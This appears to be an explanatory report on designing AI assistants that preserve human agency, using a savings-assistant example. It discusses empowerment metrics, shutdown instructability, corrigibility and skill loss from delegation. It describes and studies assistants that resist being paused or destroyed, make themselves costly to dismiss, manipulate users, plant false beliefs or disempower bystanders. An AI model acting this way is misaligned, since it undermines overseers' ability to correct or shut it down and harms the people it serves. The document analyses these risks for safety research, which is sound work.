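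Defenders answer that injury and addiction destroy far more options than a fence or a ban removes. An assistant with a long horizon would put up the fence, and would help someone who asked to be kept away from a drug. This works if the assistant scores the situations a person will probably be in next year, and not just what she could do by acting perfectly. But then it has to predict how often she will fall or relapse. Defenders suggest using the assistant's knowledge of the world in place of the child's. That knowledge covers what a fall does to a child, but not how likely this child is to fall. To estimate that, the assistant needs a model of her mistakes, and the need for such a model also makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour.

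The same difficulty arises with the saver's March request, "if the market crashes, do not let me sell." An assistant that maximised her present capacity would refuse because agreeing would remove an option, but one that predicted she would panic and lose her deposit might accept.

### When one person's assistant disempowers another

So far we have counted only one person's options. Suppose the saver and her sister share an account from which either can withdraw. If the assistant moves the balance into an account in the saver's name, her sister loses all control over it. An assistant that maximises only the saver's empowerment has no reason to avoid this, and has a reason to move the money if her sister's withdrawals limit what the saver can do.

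*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies such losses by adding a bystander to the user and the assistant. It compares the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with what it would be under one that acts at random:

bystander's loss = empowerment with the random assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

The tests used 5-by-5 grids with randomly placed walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a target, which reappeared elsewhere after each visit. The researchers trained one assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each row.

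| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score 50 percent. Most of the figures are therefore weak evidence that assistants systematically disempower bystanders, though the 96 percent is strong evidence that an assistant can. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable.

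Bystanders lost control in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. In some layouts a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user's target never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

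The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation of the user's options already assumed that the bystander moved at random. The low rate of 27 percent may therefore reflect this modelling choice more than any general advantage of empowerment.

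A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for the bystander to lose overall. It applies to actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and harm the bystander by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one, by a discounted total of at least η, and everything else it does benefits the bystander by at most ε, then the bystander loses overall when ηδ is greater than ε. The result is little more than a sum of gains and losses, but it explains why two assistants can have different effects in the same layout.

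To reduce the losses, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the reward the user collected. The layouts were probably not typical, since the table shows losses in only 27 to 56 percent for assistants that maximised only the user's empowerment. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

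### Counting goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead have the assistant measure a person's power by the goals she could attain, given how she is likely to behave. The formulas below come from their August 2026 revision of the theory, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

A goal is a set of situations that she might want to reach, such as every situation in which she owns a house. The assistant doesn't estimate which goal is hers. For each goal g on a list of possible ones, it calculates C(g), the chance that she would attain g if she pursued it, with later attainment counting for less:

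C(g) = 1 if g already holds, and otherwise γ × the average of C(g) one step later

If the process ends before she attains g, C(g) is 0. The average allows for her errors, for other people's behaviour and for what the assistant itself will do. Her individual power, in bits, is then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable goals count for more than their share. With ζ = 2, a single step and no discounting, the results are as follows.

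| What she can attain | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Four goals, each with probability 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.7 bits |
| Four goals, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| One goal, for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four goals, each with probability 0.25 whatever she does | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The app with the secret code, in the last row, has an empowerment of 2 bits but gives her −2 bits of power because she can't choose the right button. Power also differs between two irrevocable takeovers that both have an empowerment of 0. An assistant that always buys the safe fund leaves her with 0 bits of power, while one that picks among four results at random leaves her with −2.

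These sums count only the outcomes in the table. The full theory requires every situation, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal on the list. That goal adds 1 to the sum, so her power cannot fall below zero.

### From one person to everyone

To combine several people's power, the 2026 theory uses

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

with one term in the sum for each person. A larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to whoever has least. Take ξ = 1, and suppose the saver and her sister have 2 bits each. Their group power is 1. If the assistant shifts one bit from the sister to the saver, so that they have 1 and 3, group power falls to 0.68. The simple sum in the bystander experiment would be 4 in both cases.

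The assistant also has to weigh power now against power later, and to allow for chance. Its long-term objective is

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σₜ γᵗ × 2^(−η × Pₜ) )^ρ ]

Pₜ is group power t steps from now, and γ here is the assistant's own discount factor. A larger η penalises periods of low power more heavily, and a larger ρ does the same for uncertainty.

The assistant maximises this objective softly, which means it usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. An action that scores one bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely, or 32 times if β is 5. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because the measure may miss some aspects of power, and an assistant that maximised it strictly could seriously damage those aspects.

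The new objective only partly solves the problem of spending. If the assistant never lets the saver spend, she can't reach goals that cost money, so her present power falls. Suppose she could take a holiday this month or keep the money. She has 1 bit of power this month if the assistant leaves the choice to her and 0 if it blocks the holiday. In each later month she will have 2 bits if she kept the money and 1 bit if she spent it. The assistant considers the two choices equally likely.

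With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the penalty is 1 for a month with 0 bits, 0.5 for a month with 1 bit and 0.25 for a month with 2 bits. The assistant minimises the expected total penalty. Leaving the choice to her gives a penalty of 0.5 now and an average of 0.375 in each later month, while blocking the holiday gives 1 now and 0.25 in each later month. Without discounting, the assistant therefore blocks the holiday if the effect on her later options lasts more than four months. With a discount factor below 0.8 a month, it would leave the choice to her even if the effect were permanent, but it would also give almost no weight to a house five years away.

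### What the axioms establish

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives these formulas from axioms, which are conditions the authors think any reasonable measure should meet. The axioms do not fully determine the formulas.

| Quantity | Main conditions | What they force | What the authors choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining a goal | Unreachable goals score 0 and attained ones 1; other scores depend only on the scores one step later | A transformed average of the later scores | A plain discounted average |
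| One person's power | All goals count alike; unreachable ones add nothing; reliability is better; equal delays don't change rankings; independent situations add up | log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ with ζ above 1, up to a choice of unit | ζ = 2, measured in bits |
| Group power | All people count alike; adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing; equal delays don't change rankings; evening out power helps, or some losses are beyond compensation; for one person, independent situations add up | The group formula with ξ above 0, up to a choice of unit | The size of ξ |
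| Power over time | Earlier power counts for more; equal delays don't change rankings | One of three forms | The form that penalises uneven power |
| Power under uncertainty | Only the probabilities of possible futures matter; equal delays don't change rankings | One of three forms | The form that penalises uncertainty |

For one person's power, the first two conditions, together with continuity and a form of independence, imply that the measure adds up a score for each goal. The preference for reliability makes that score rise faster and faster with C(g). The condition on delays makes the score equal to C(g) raised to a constant exponent ζ, and the condition on independent situations means taking the logarithm of the sum. The argument for ζ = 2 is that it makes the measure symmetric: someone with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces k equally likely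 outcomes and can't influence them has −log₂ k bits.

These proofs derive the formula from the axioms, so anyone who rejects an axiom can reject the formula. For example, the preference for reliability makes one fund that she can obtain with certainty (0 bits) better than two funds that she can each obtain half the time (−1 bit). The condition that all goals count alike is open to the earlier objection about options nobody wants.

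The axioms for group power imply that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain for k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, keeping one person's last two-way choice outweighs any gain for one such other person, and with ξ = 3 it outweighs any gain for seven. The authors acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

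### Orders, commitments and irreversible acts

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves what the assistant would do in four stylised situations, each with a single person. The first is choosing how many options to offer. A noisily rational person picks from a menu of k items, of which she wants one, and longer menus lead to more mistakes. Her power is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

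where β is now her own reliability. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has six funds. She gets the one she wants 60 percent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With sixty funds she would get it 11 percent of the time and have −0.4 bits, although her empowerment would have risen from 2.6 bits to 5.9.

The second result is that the assistant eventually obeys an order, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal behind it. It may ask for confirmation first, since the order could be a mistake. If the act is irreversible, waiting also leaves her free to change her mind for longer. In the worked case, she wants one of two things, gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and discounts each step by 1 percent. Obeying at once gives her 0.67 bits, asking for one confirmation gives 0.89 and asking for two gives 0.88, so the assistant asks once. If she gave the wrong answer only 1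 percent of the time, it would obey at once.

This assistant asks only to make sure that the order is the one she meant to give, which is a different reason from the one in the off-switch game. It has no belief about which order would be good for her, so it can't overrule her on the grounds that it knows better.

The third result is about commitments. Suppose the assistant can commit to a plan in advance, and the person is perfectly rational and allows for anything the assistant has not ruled out. Then announcing and committing to the plan it would have followed anyway is at least as good for her power as any alternative, and usually better, because she can plan around it. For example, a savings assistant might commit to holding all orders for a week whenever she types "wait". Commitments like this make the effects of her words predictable, and Heitzig and Potham expect this to lead an assistant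 without any model of her actual goal to follow her instructions. Their 2025 version instead encouraged commitments by modelling the person as expecting the worst action that the assistant had not ruled out. They chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

In the last, less reassuring result, the assistant has a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because losing the assistant would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to use it too often or thinks she depends on it too much.

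With ξ and η at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and comparing only a working pause button with no buttons at all, the objective favours keeping the pause button when

p < 1 / (0.99 × (2^d − 1))

Here p is the chance that she has the assistant paused in any step, and d is how many bits she loses while it is paused. If d is 1, the assistant always leaves the button working. If d is 2, it does so only when p is below 34 percent, and if d is 5, only when p is below 3 percent. The published proof seems to use the number of bits where the objective calls for a power of two, so its limits on p are higher. For a loss of 10 bits, its limit is about 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,000 here. Either way, the more useful the assistant believes itself to be, the less willing it is to let her pause it. An assistant that followed only this objective would not guarantee that she could always revoke her delegation.

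Heitzig and Potham offer other predictions as hypotheses, without a formal analysis. They expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, to divide resources fairly evenly, and to hand someone a dangerous tool only if she is unlikely to hurt herself with it. They also expect some less welcome behaviour. The assistant might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would leave them less able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects would occur only where they increase human power as the formula measures it.

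The 2025 paper also has a small experiment in which a simulated person stood behind a locked door. The assistant didn't know where she wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This shows that a computer can learn from the objective in one tiny world, but it doesn't test the fair division of power, because only one person was present.

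### The assumptions that carry the weight

This approach avoids inferring the person's actual goal, but it needs an accurate model of how she would behave under every goal she might have. If the assistant underestimated her reliability and set β to 1 instead of 2, it would offer her two funds instead of six. If it overestimated her reliability, it would offer too many. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also warns that training this model alongside the assistant could lead to wishful thinking about how people behave.

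The list of possible goals matters just as much. Suppose the saver would panic in a crash and sell 60 percent of the time even if her goal was to hold. If the list has just two goals, being invested afterwards and being out of the market, she has 0.21 bits of power without the lock she requested in March and 0 bits with it, so the assistant refuses the lock. It would prefer a delay that let her attain either goal with probability 0.9, which would give her 0.70 bits. Now suppose the list replaces the goal of being invested with eight separate goals that require it, such as buying a house or starting a business. The lock then raises her power from 1.2 bits to 3, so the assistant agrees to it, even though her preferences and her chance of panicking are the same.

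A list can also be biased because it describes some goals in more detail than others. If it counted ten nearly identical versions of the risky fund as separate goals, access to all ten would be worth 3.3 bits, while a real choice between the safe fund and one risky fund would be worth 1 bit. The 2026 paper proposes treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result would then depend on how finely the assistant's model divides the world into states.

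The same paper describes a precaution against dependence, in which the assistant plans as if there were a small chance at every step that it will stop working. This gives the assistant less reason to leave people unable to manage without it. The researchers also call for tests with real people, faster methods of calculation, and independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

They also suggest a middle way, in which the assistant weights each goal by the probability that the person has it and updates those weights as it watches her. If it learned quickly, it would behave much like the assistant in an assistance game, and if it learned slowly, it would mostly keep her options open. Weighting would stop it from adding funds that nobody wants, but a wrong model of her mistakes could then distort the weights as well as the estimate of what she can attain.

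## Should agency be a goal or a limit?

Heitzig and Potham's assistant has people's power as its only objective. Most savers would also want good returns, so a designer has to decide how to combine reward with the person's agency, meaning her ability to determine what happens. The designer can measure agency as empowerment or by the goals the person could attain.

One design treats agency as a goal and adds it to the reward:

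maximise E[reward] + λ × E[agency]

λ (lambda) is the price of agency, meaning how much reward the assistant will give up for one more unit of it. Du and colleagues trained their copilot on a sum like this, with c in place of λ. The other design treats agency as a limit:

maximise E[reward], subject to agency ≥ floor

Suppose the savings assistant compares two plans for the coming year. In a takeover, it makes every decision and the saver can't step in until the year is over. In a shared decision, it recommends a fund each month and she places the order.

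| Plan | Reward | Agency | Sum with λ = 1 | Sum with λ = 2 | Meets a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Shared decision | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Yes |

Sharing yields 3 fewer points of reward than the takeover but 2 more units of agency, so sharing has the higher sum only when λ exceeds 1.5. A floor of 1 unit of agency rules out the takeover whatever its reward. If the takeover's reward were 1,000, sharing would have the higher sum only when λ exceeded 496.5, but the floor would still rule out the takeover.

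Whether that is good depends on where the 1,000 comes from. It might reflect a real benefit, as when a thief is emptying her accounts and only the assistant can act in time. She would probably want the assistant to take over then. But the figure might also come from a faulty reward function, like the ones in Carey's examples. An assistant that maximises the sum will act on the error, and the larger the error, the more likely it is to outweigh her agency. A floor on her agency protects her from errors in the reward, but it also prevents some takeovers that would have been worthwhile.

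### A price that adjusts

The standard tool for a series of decisions is the constrained Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process by giving each action in each state a second score, here agency, and setting a limit on the expected total of that score. The best policy is the one with the most reward among those that satisfy the limit.

One way to find it is to turn the limit back into a price:

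score = reward + λ × (agency − floor)

The computer starts with a low λ and finds the policy with the best score. If that policy leaves too little agency, the computer raises λ and tries again. If the policy leaves more than enough, the computer lowers λ, though never below 0. With a floor of 1, the takeover scores 10 − λ and sharing scores 7 + λ, so λ settles at 1.5, where the two scores are equal. If the takeover earned 1,000 instead of 10, λ would rise to 496.5. If sharing earned more than the takeover, λ would fall to 0, because meeting the floor would not reduce the reward. A floor therefore adjusts the weight on agency to each case, while a weighted sum uses the same weight in all of them.

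The price also shows what the limit costs. At 1.5, raising the floor from 1 to 1.1 loses 0.15 points of reward.

But when the two plans tie, the computer can choose between them at random. If it tosses a coin and takes over on heads, her agency averages exactly 1 and the reward averages 8.5, which is better than the 7 from always sharing. The standard constrained process allows this because it limits only the average. If the takeover were permanent, the saver would have an even chance of never deciding again. A designer who wants to protect her therefore has to apply the floor to every outcome rather than to the average.

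The designer also needs a measure of agency and a baseline for the floor. If the assistant must leave her each month with at least 90 percent of the previous month's agency, it could reduce her agency from 2 bits to 0.16 in two years without breaking the rule. A floor equal to the agency she would have had without the assistant would prevent this slow loss, but nobody can observe how much that is, and it may be very low if she managed badly alone. A flaw in the measure also matters more when an assistant looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. The app with the secret code would meet an empowerment floor of 2 bits, although she can't use it to get what she wants.

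### Why serving her intent may not be enough

A designer might hope to avoid all this by relying on the reward function, which can include v, the value the saver places on ordering for herself.

*Position* (2024), by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, argues that satisfying a person's intentions is not enough to protect her agency, even if the assistant is truthful. The assistant can influence what she intends, so she can gradually lose control while it satisfies her intentions at every step. In the online discussion *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, one of the researchers adds that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far agency can fall. If a system can also predict what people will do next, their intentions become a weaker safeguard.

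In the savings example, suppose placing an order takes 1 point of effort and the value she gets from choosing for herself, v, is 1.5, so she is better off placing the orders herself. The assistant gives her good fund recommendations every month, and she follows them with less and less thought. If v falls by 10 percent a month, it drops below 1 after four months. From then on, an assistant that serves her current wishes should take over, and she will agree to this even though it has never lied to her or acted against her intent.

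Mitelut and colleagues also simulated simple environments in which agents used temporal-difference learning to recommend actions. In this method, a program adjusts its estimate of an action's value by a fraction of the gap between the result it expected and the result it got. The simulations show that agency can be lost in such a setting, but they don't measure how often this happens to real people or how large the loss is. For example, a savings assistant that learns this way might try the safe fund first, record a gain, and recommend that fund every month afterwards without ever trying the risky one.

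One proposal is to judge an assistant by what people will be able to do later, as well as by whether they approve now. Its proponents also argue that AI systems, more than people, will increasingly have to make these judgements, which follows from their argument because a person whose intentions have shifted is a poor judge of the shift. But this gives the assistant authority over a question about a person's own freedom, and someone who disagreed with its assessment would have little recourse.

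The argument supports treating agency separately in the design, but does not settle whether it should be a goal or a limit. *Position* says that agency may need to be "separated and explicitly optimized for", which fits a goal. The online discussion is closer to treating agency as a limit. It says agency should probably be outside standard optimisation altogether, because optimisation puts pressure on everything else people value.

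### Checking every want separately

A designer can also set a limit without choosing a number of bits, by requiring that the assistant not get in the person's way. Turner calls an assistant non-obstructive if, for every goal on a list, switching it on leaves the person no worse off than leaving it off, given how she would behave if she had that goal.

An assistant that always buys the safe fund, and that the saver can't dismiss, earns her 1 a month. This helps her if her θ is 2, because her own noisy choices would average −0.3, but it obstructs her if her θ is 1, because they would average 2.9. A gain under one θ can't make up for a loss under another, as it could in an ordinary expected reward. If she could dismiss the assistant at once and free of charge, and did so whenever it served her badly, it would pass under both values of θ.

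The list of goals needs to exclude some, because any assistant obstructs the goal of having no assistant switched on, and any irreversible act puts some goal out of reach. Turner's definition describes what would actually happen, but it does not include a method for building an assistant that meets it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, connect non-obstruction to something a designer can specify more directly, which is what happens when the person says stop. In their model, the assistant acts, she decides whether to request a shutdown, and the assistant decides whether to comply. They count a shutdown only if every other program the assistant has set to work also stops. Her utility, U, is 0 at a neutral level. They call an assistant shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

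- **Obedience.** If she requests a shutdown, it shuts down with certainty. This covers requests she would never actually make.
- **Vigilance.** The assistant ensures that she requests a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would expect to be worse off if it continued. She may also request one when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution.** If it were shut down, her expected utility would be at least 0.

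They prove that an assistant that meets all three conditions leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, she tells the assistant to stop and it does. Her expected utility is therefore at least what a shutdown would give her, which the caution condition ensures is at least 0.

The savings example shows why each condition is necessary. Suppose keeping the assistant is worth 4 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and dismissing it is worth 0. If she always recognises the bad case and the assistant obeys, she averages 2.8. If she misses half of the bad cases, she averages −0.2, even though the assistant obeys every request. Now suppose she always recognises the bad case, but the assistant has put her money into accounts that would cost her 30 to close. Dismissing it would then be worth −30, so she keeps it even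 in the bad case and averages −3.2. The assistant is obedient and she is vigilant, but the caution condition excludes this assistant because it has made itself too expensive to dismiss.

Carey and Everitt also prove that an assistant is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her wants and behaviour that keeps her vigilant. So even if she changes her mind, such an assistant leaves her at least as well off as shutting it down would. The comparison is with shutting the assistant down after it has already acted, not with never having switched it on, so the account with the closing fee passes this test and fails only on caution.

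An assistant can prevent harm without leaving the person in control. Carey and Everitt define a shutdown-aligned assistant as one that stops whenever stopping would be better for the person, whether or not the person asks. If the assistant is also cautious, the person's expected utility is at least 0, the utility of shutting down. But in their example, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what he really wants, and does the opposite of what he says. He gets a good result until he comes to care about being obeyed, and then his utility is −1. Such an assistant protects the person's interests only while its model of those interests is accurate.

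### What the conditions leave open

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a reward function with the three conditions as constraints. If any policy meets the conditions, the one the algorithm returns does too, and is therefore shutdown instructable. The paper compares this algorithm with two methods that instead try to remove the assistant's reason to resist shutdown.

The first method, utility indifference, gives the assistant the matching reward for shutting down that Carey considered. The assistant then plans as if it will never be told to shut down, so it may set up other programs that nobody can shut down. Under the second, causal indifference, the assistant prepares both for being told to shut down and for being left running, but ignores its own influence on which she chooses. It therefore has a reason to keep shutdown possible, but none to keep her properly informed.

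In theory, the constrained algorithm has no such gap, but two of its conditions refer to the person's true utility, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who knew it could simply maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. Other AI systems could debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, which would help with vigilance, and penalties for large or irreversible effects would help with caution. It is unclear whether these approximations are close enough, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one. In the savings example, a woman who overlooked one bad case in a hundred would still average 2.74, so falling slightly short of perfect vigilance can be harmless, but it would not be if the bad case cost her her house.

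Obedience doesn't depend on her values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Shutting down the savings assistant would have to include cancelling its standing orders and handing over the passwords.

The conditions also permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would not shut it down, because she is better off with it. She still controls whether it runs, but not everything it persuades her to do.

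### Correction as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes dropping the reward altogether and building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower a designated person to guide, correct and control them. With no other goal to protect, such a model would accept shutdown or new goals without resistance, explain its reasoning and its flaws, and ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous steps.

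The case for giving the assistant a single goal is that every additional goal gives it a reason to resist correction. An assistant with no stake in investment returns has nothing to weigh against the saver's instruction to stop investing. If it also aims for high returns, stopping sets back that goal, and the designer must then make sure that the saver's power to correct the assistant always takes priority.

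Potham and Harms illustrate their view with three cases. A system told to throw away all the food in a pantry fails if it donates the usable cans to a food bank, because it is pursuing something other than its owner's control. A system that finds a refrigerator door open should close it and report this, since its owner can easily warm the food again but can't unspoil it. A system told to draw cats should draw them, because ignoring an instruction would affect people's power to correct it, even though the pictures themselves wouldn't.

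The last case is their answer to the worry that such an assistant would be useless. It does useful work because people tell it to, but without instructions it has little reason to care how well they do. Suppose two plans leave the saver equally able to correct the assistant, but one earns her 7 and the other 1. An assistant with a weighted sum or a floor would pick the first. Until she told it to seek returns, this assistant would have at most an indirect reason to pick that plan, such as keeping her solvent enough to keep supervising it.

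It also rules out refusing on ethical grounds. In another of the cases, refusing to write a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust counts as a failure. Potham and Harms want technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them, and certification for the people in charge. These precautions are reasonable, but they bring back constraints that the person can't override, and someone has to specify them.

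A single goal also depends on a good definition. Harms once proposed a formula for the person's power and later withdrew it. The formula uses two randomly drawn sets of values, the person's own and a test set. It scores two outcomes by the test set, the one she would get by requesting what the test set favours and the one she gets by requesting what she herself favours. Her power is the first score minus the second. The subtraction was meant to give a person with no power a score of zero.

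In the savings example, suppose each set of values is equally likely to favour the safe fund or the risky one. The favoured fund is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and losing all the money is worth −10 under either set. An obedient assistant scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An assistant that obeys only when she asks for something she does not want, and destroys the money when her request is sincere, scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, because the second term falls further than the first. Since real people usually ask for what they want, maximising the formula would ruin them. The flaw is in this one formula, not the whole idea, but it went unnoticed in a safety proposal.

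Potham and Harms also hope that a nearly correct version would help its developers fix its remaining flaws, and so become easier to correct over time. Harms has since become less confident of this, because a small improvement in behaviour may require a large change to the underlying model. Their paper proposes experiments but reports no results. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

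This assistant can follow the saver's instruction "from now on, you decide" if she can withdraw it. The assistant chooses the funds, reports what it has done and stops when told. But suppose she adds, "and ignore me if I change my mind." Following her instructions is normally compatible with protecting her power to give them, but now the assistant must either disobey her or end the power it exists to protect.

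### May she waive the limit?

The same question arises for a floor, because she is asking the assistant to ignore a rule meant to protect her agency. If the assistant refuses, the designer's judgement replaces hers, which is an odd result for such a rule. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' rule for refusals, she could waive a limit that protects only herself, but not one that protects her sister's share of a joint account.

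But a waiver that she cannot withdraw also binds her later, when she may know more. Suppose the assistant estimates the value of a year's takeover at 10 but overlooks a one in five chance that her circumstances change halfway through. After the change, its decisions would leave her 15 worse off over the rest of the year instead of 5 better off. A shared decision would still earn its usual 7.

| Arrangement | Average reward over the year |
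|---|---|
| Takeover she cannot end | 6.0 |
| Shared decision | 7.0 |
| Takeover she can end at any time | 9.7 |

If she notices the change and can end the takeover, she does better than if she had shared the decisions from the start. Otherwise, she does worse. Giving up her right to take the decisions back gains her nothing here, so there is a good case for letting her waive the minimum on how much she decides, but not that right.

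A waivable limit also gives the assistant an incentive to persuade the person to waive it. In the original example, a waiver raises the reward the assistant can earn by 3 points. If it wrongly believes that the takeover is worth 1,000, a waiver raises the reward it expects by 993, so the more it overestimates the takeover's value, the stronger its incentive to persuade her. A designer could have the assistant plan as if its actions could not affect her decision to waive, as in causal indifference, or have it accept only waivers that she proposes herself and confirms a week later. Neither safeguard would rule out a waiver she came to want through months of following good advice, as in Mitelut and colleagues' argument.

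Always keeping the exit open also has a drawback, because she sometimes wants to give it up. In March she asked the assistant not to let her sell in a crash. A floor of 1 that applies every month rules out a lock that leaves her no choice for a month. A floor on the yearly average would allow the lock, since eleven months at 2 and one at 0 average 1.8, but it would also allow the assistant to take over for six months without asking her. A monthly floor that she can suspend for a stated purpose and a fixed period allows the lock but prevents the assistant from taking over for six months without asking.

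## How can help take account of a person's future skill?

A floor on the saver's agency lets her take her decisions back, but it doesn't ensure that she will still make them well. The models so far treat her competence (how well she would decide without the assistant) as fixed. But people get better at what they do often and worse at what they stop doing. So when an assistant takes over a decision, she gets worse at making it, and she may have to make it again later.

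A modeller can allow for this by adding her skill to the state. Let k be the probability that she picks the right fund in a given month. With invented figures, k changes as follows:

- after a month in which she decides, new k = k + 0.1 × (1 − k);
- after a month in which the assistant decides, new k = 0.95 × k.

Practice closes a tenth of the gap between the person's skill and 1, and she loses 5 percent of her current skill in an idle month. Because skill is now part of the state, an assistant that plans ahead counts the lost skill as a disadvantage of taking over.

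### A two-year calculation

Suppose her skill starts at 0.6 and the assistant picks the right fund 90 percent of the time. An assistant that considers only the current month takes over at once, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. It never hands the decision back, because her skill keeps falling. Over two years, the main possibilities compare as follows.

| What happens | Right choices in 24 months | Her skill at the end |
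|---|---|---|
| She decides every month | 20.3 | 0.97 |
| The assistant decides every month | 21.6 | 0.18 |
| The assistant decides for a year, then vanishes | 18.0 | 0.81 |

She might lose the assistant because its maker closes down or raises the price beyond what she can afford. If the chance of this is q, a takeover yields 21.6 − 3.65q right choices on average, so practice leads to more right choices once q passes about 35 percent, though that threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

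| Change to the example | Practice wins once the risk passes |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| She forgets nothing in idle months | 77% |
| Her skill halves every three idle months | 22% |
| Practice can't raise her skill above 0.85 | 80% |

The length of the plan also matters. From the fifteenth month of practice she chooses better than the assistant, so over 40 months or more, practising throughout gives better results than a full takeover, even if the assistant always remains available. If her skill could never exceed the assistant's 0.85, practising could improve results only if she might lose the assistant.

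Falling skill also affects the off-switch game, where the assistant stops deferring to a person whose error rate is too high. She then gets less practice and her error rate rises, which gives the assistant even less reason to defer to her.

### When reliance follows results

In this calculation, somebody fixes the plan in advance. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let it change with experience. A person faces a stream of similar tasks, delegates a share p of them to an AI, and sees how well she and the AI do. If k is her skill and a is the AI's, both between 0 and 1, then

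rate of change of k = k(1 − k) × [ (1 − p)(1 − k) − Δpk ]

rate of change of p = r·p(1 − p) × [ (1 − k)² − (1 − a)² ]

In the first equation, she gains skill from tasks she does herself and loses it through tasks she delegates. Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the second, she delegates more whenever her average error, measured as the squared shortfall from perfect skill, is larger than the AI's. The parameter r sets how quickly she adjusts. An assistant that took on more work whenever it outperformed her would follow the same equation.

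If p never changes, her skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. In the savings example, forgetting is half as strong as learning, so deciding every other month would keep her skill at around two thirds.

If a person's level of delegation p adapts, she almost always ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. The curve passes through the point where k = a and p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa). It rises with skill, so an expert can start out delegating more than a beginner and still reach full skill.

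Small differences at the start can therefore decide the outcome. Under the paper's default values, with an AI of skill 0.5, Δ = 2 and r = 3, a person with a skill of 0.4 who begins by delegating 20 percent of her tasks ends with full skill. If she begins with 30 percent, she ends with none. If the AI's skill is 0.6 instead, she loses her skill even if she starts at 20 percent. For any starting point short of the extremes, a skilled enough AI would cause this loss.

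A person who starts out less skilled than the AI gets better results at first by delegating, so she has little early warning of the loss. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always ends, at the latest when she would have overtaken the AI by practising alone. If her skill starts at 0.4, overtaking the AI this way would take 0.7 of the model's time units when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 10.9 when it is 0.9, so the loss can go unnoticed for much longer with a better AI.

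A stronger AI also makes the loss smaller. Someone who ends up delegating everything has an average error of (1 − a)², which is 0.25 with the weaker AI and 0.01 with the stronger one. As long as a very good AI remains available, losing her skill makes her results only slightly worse. The model assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect. If people reached a limit below the AI's skill, full delegation would permanently give better results than working alone.

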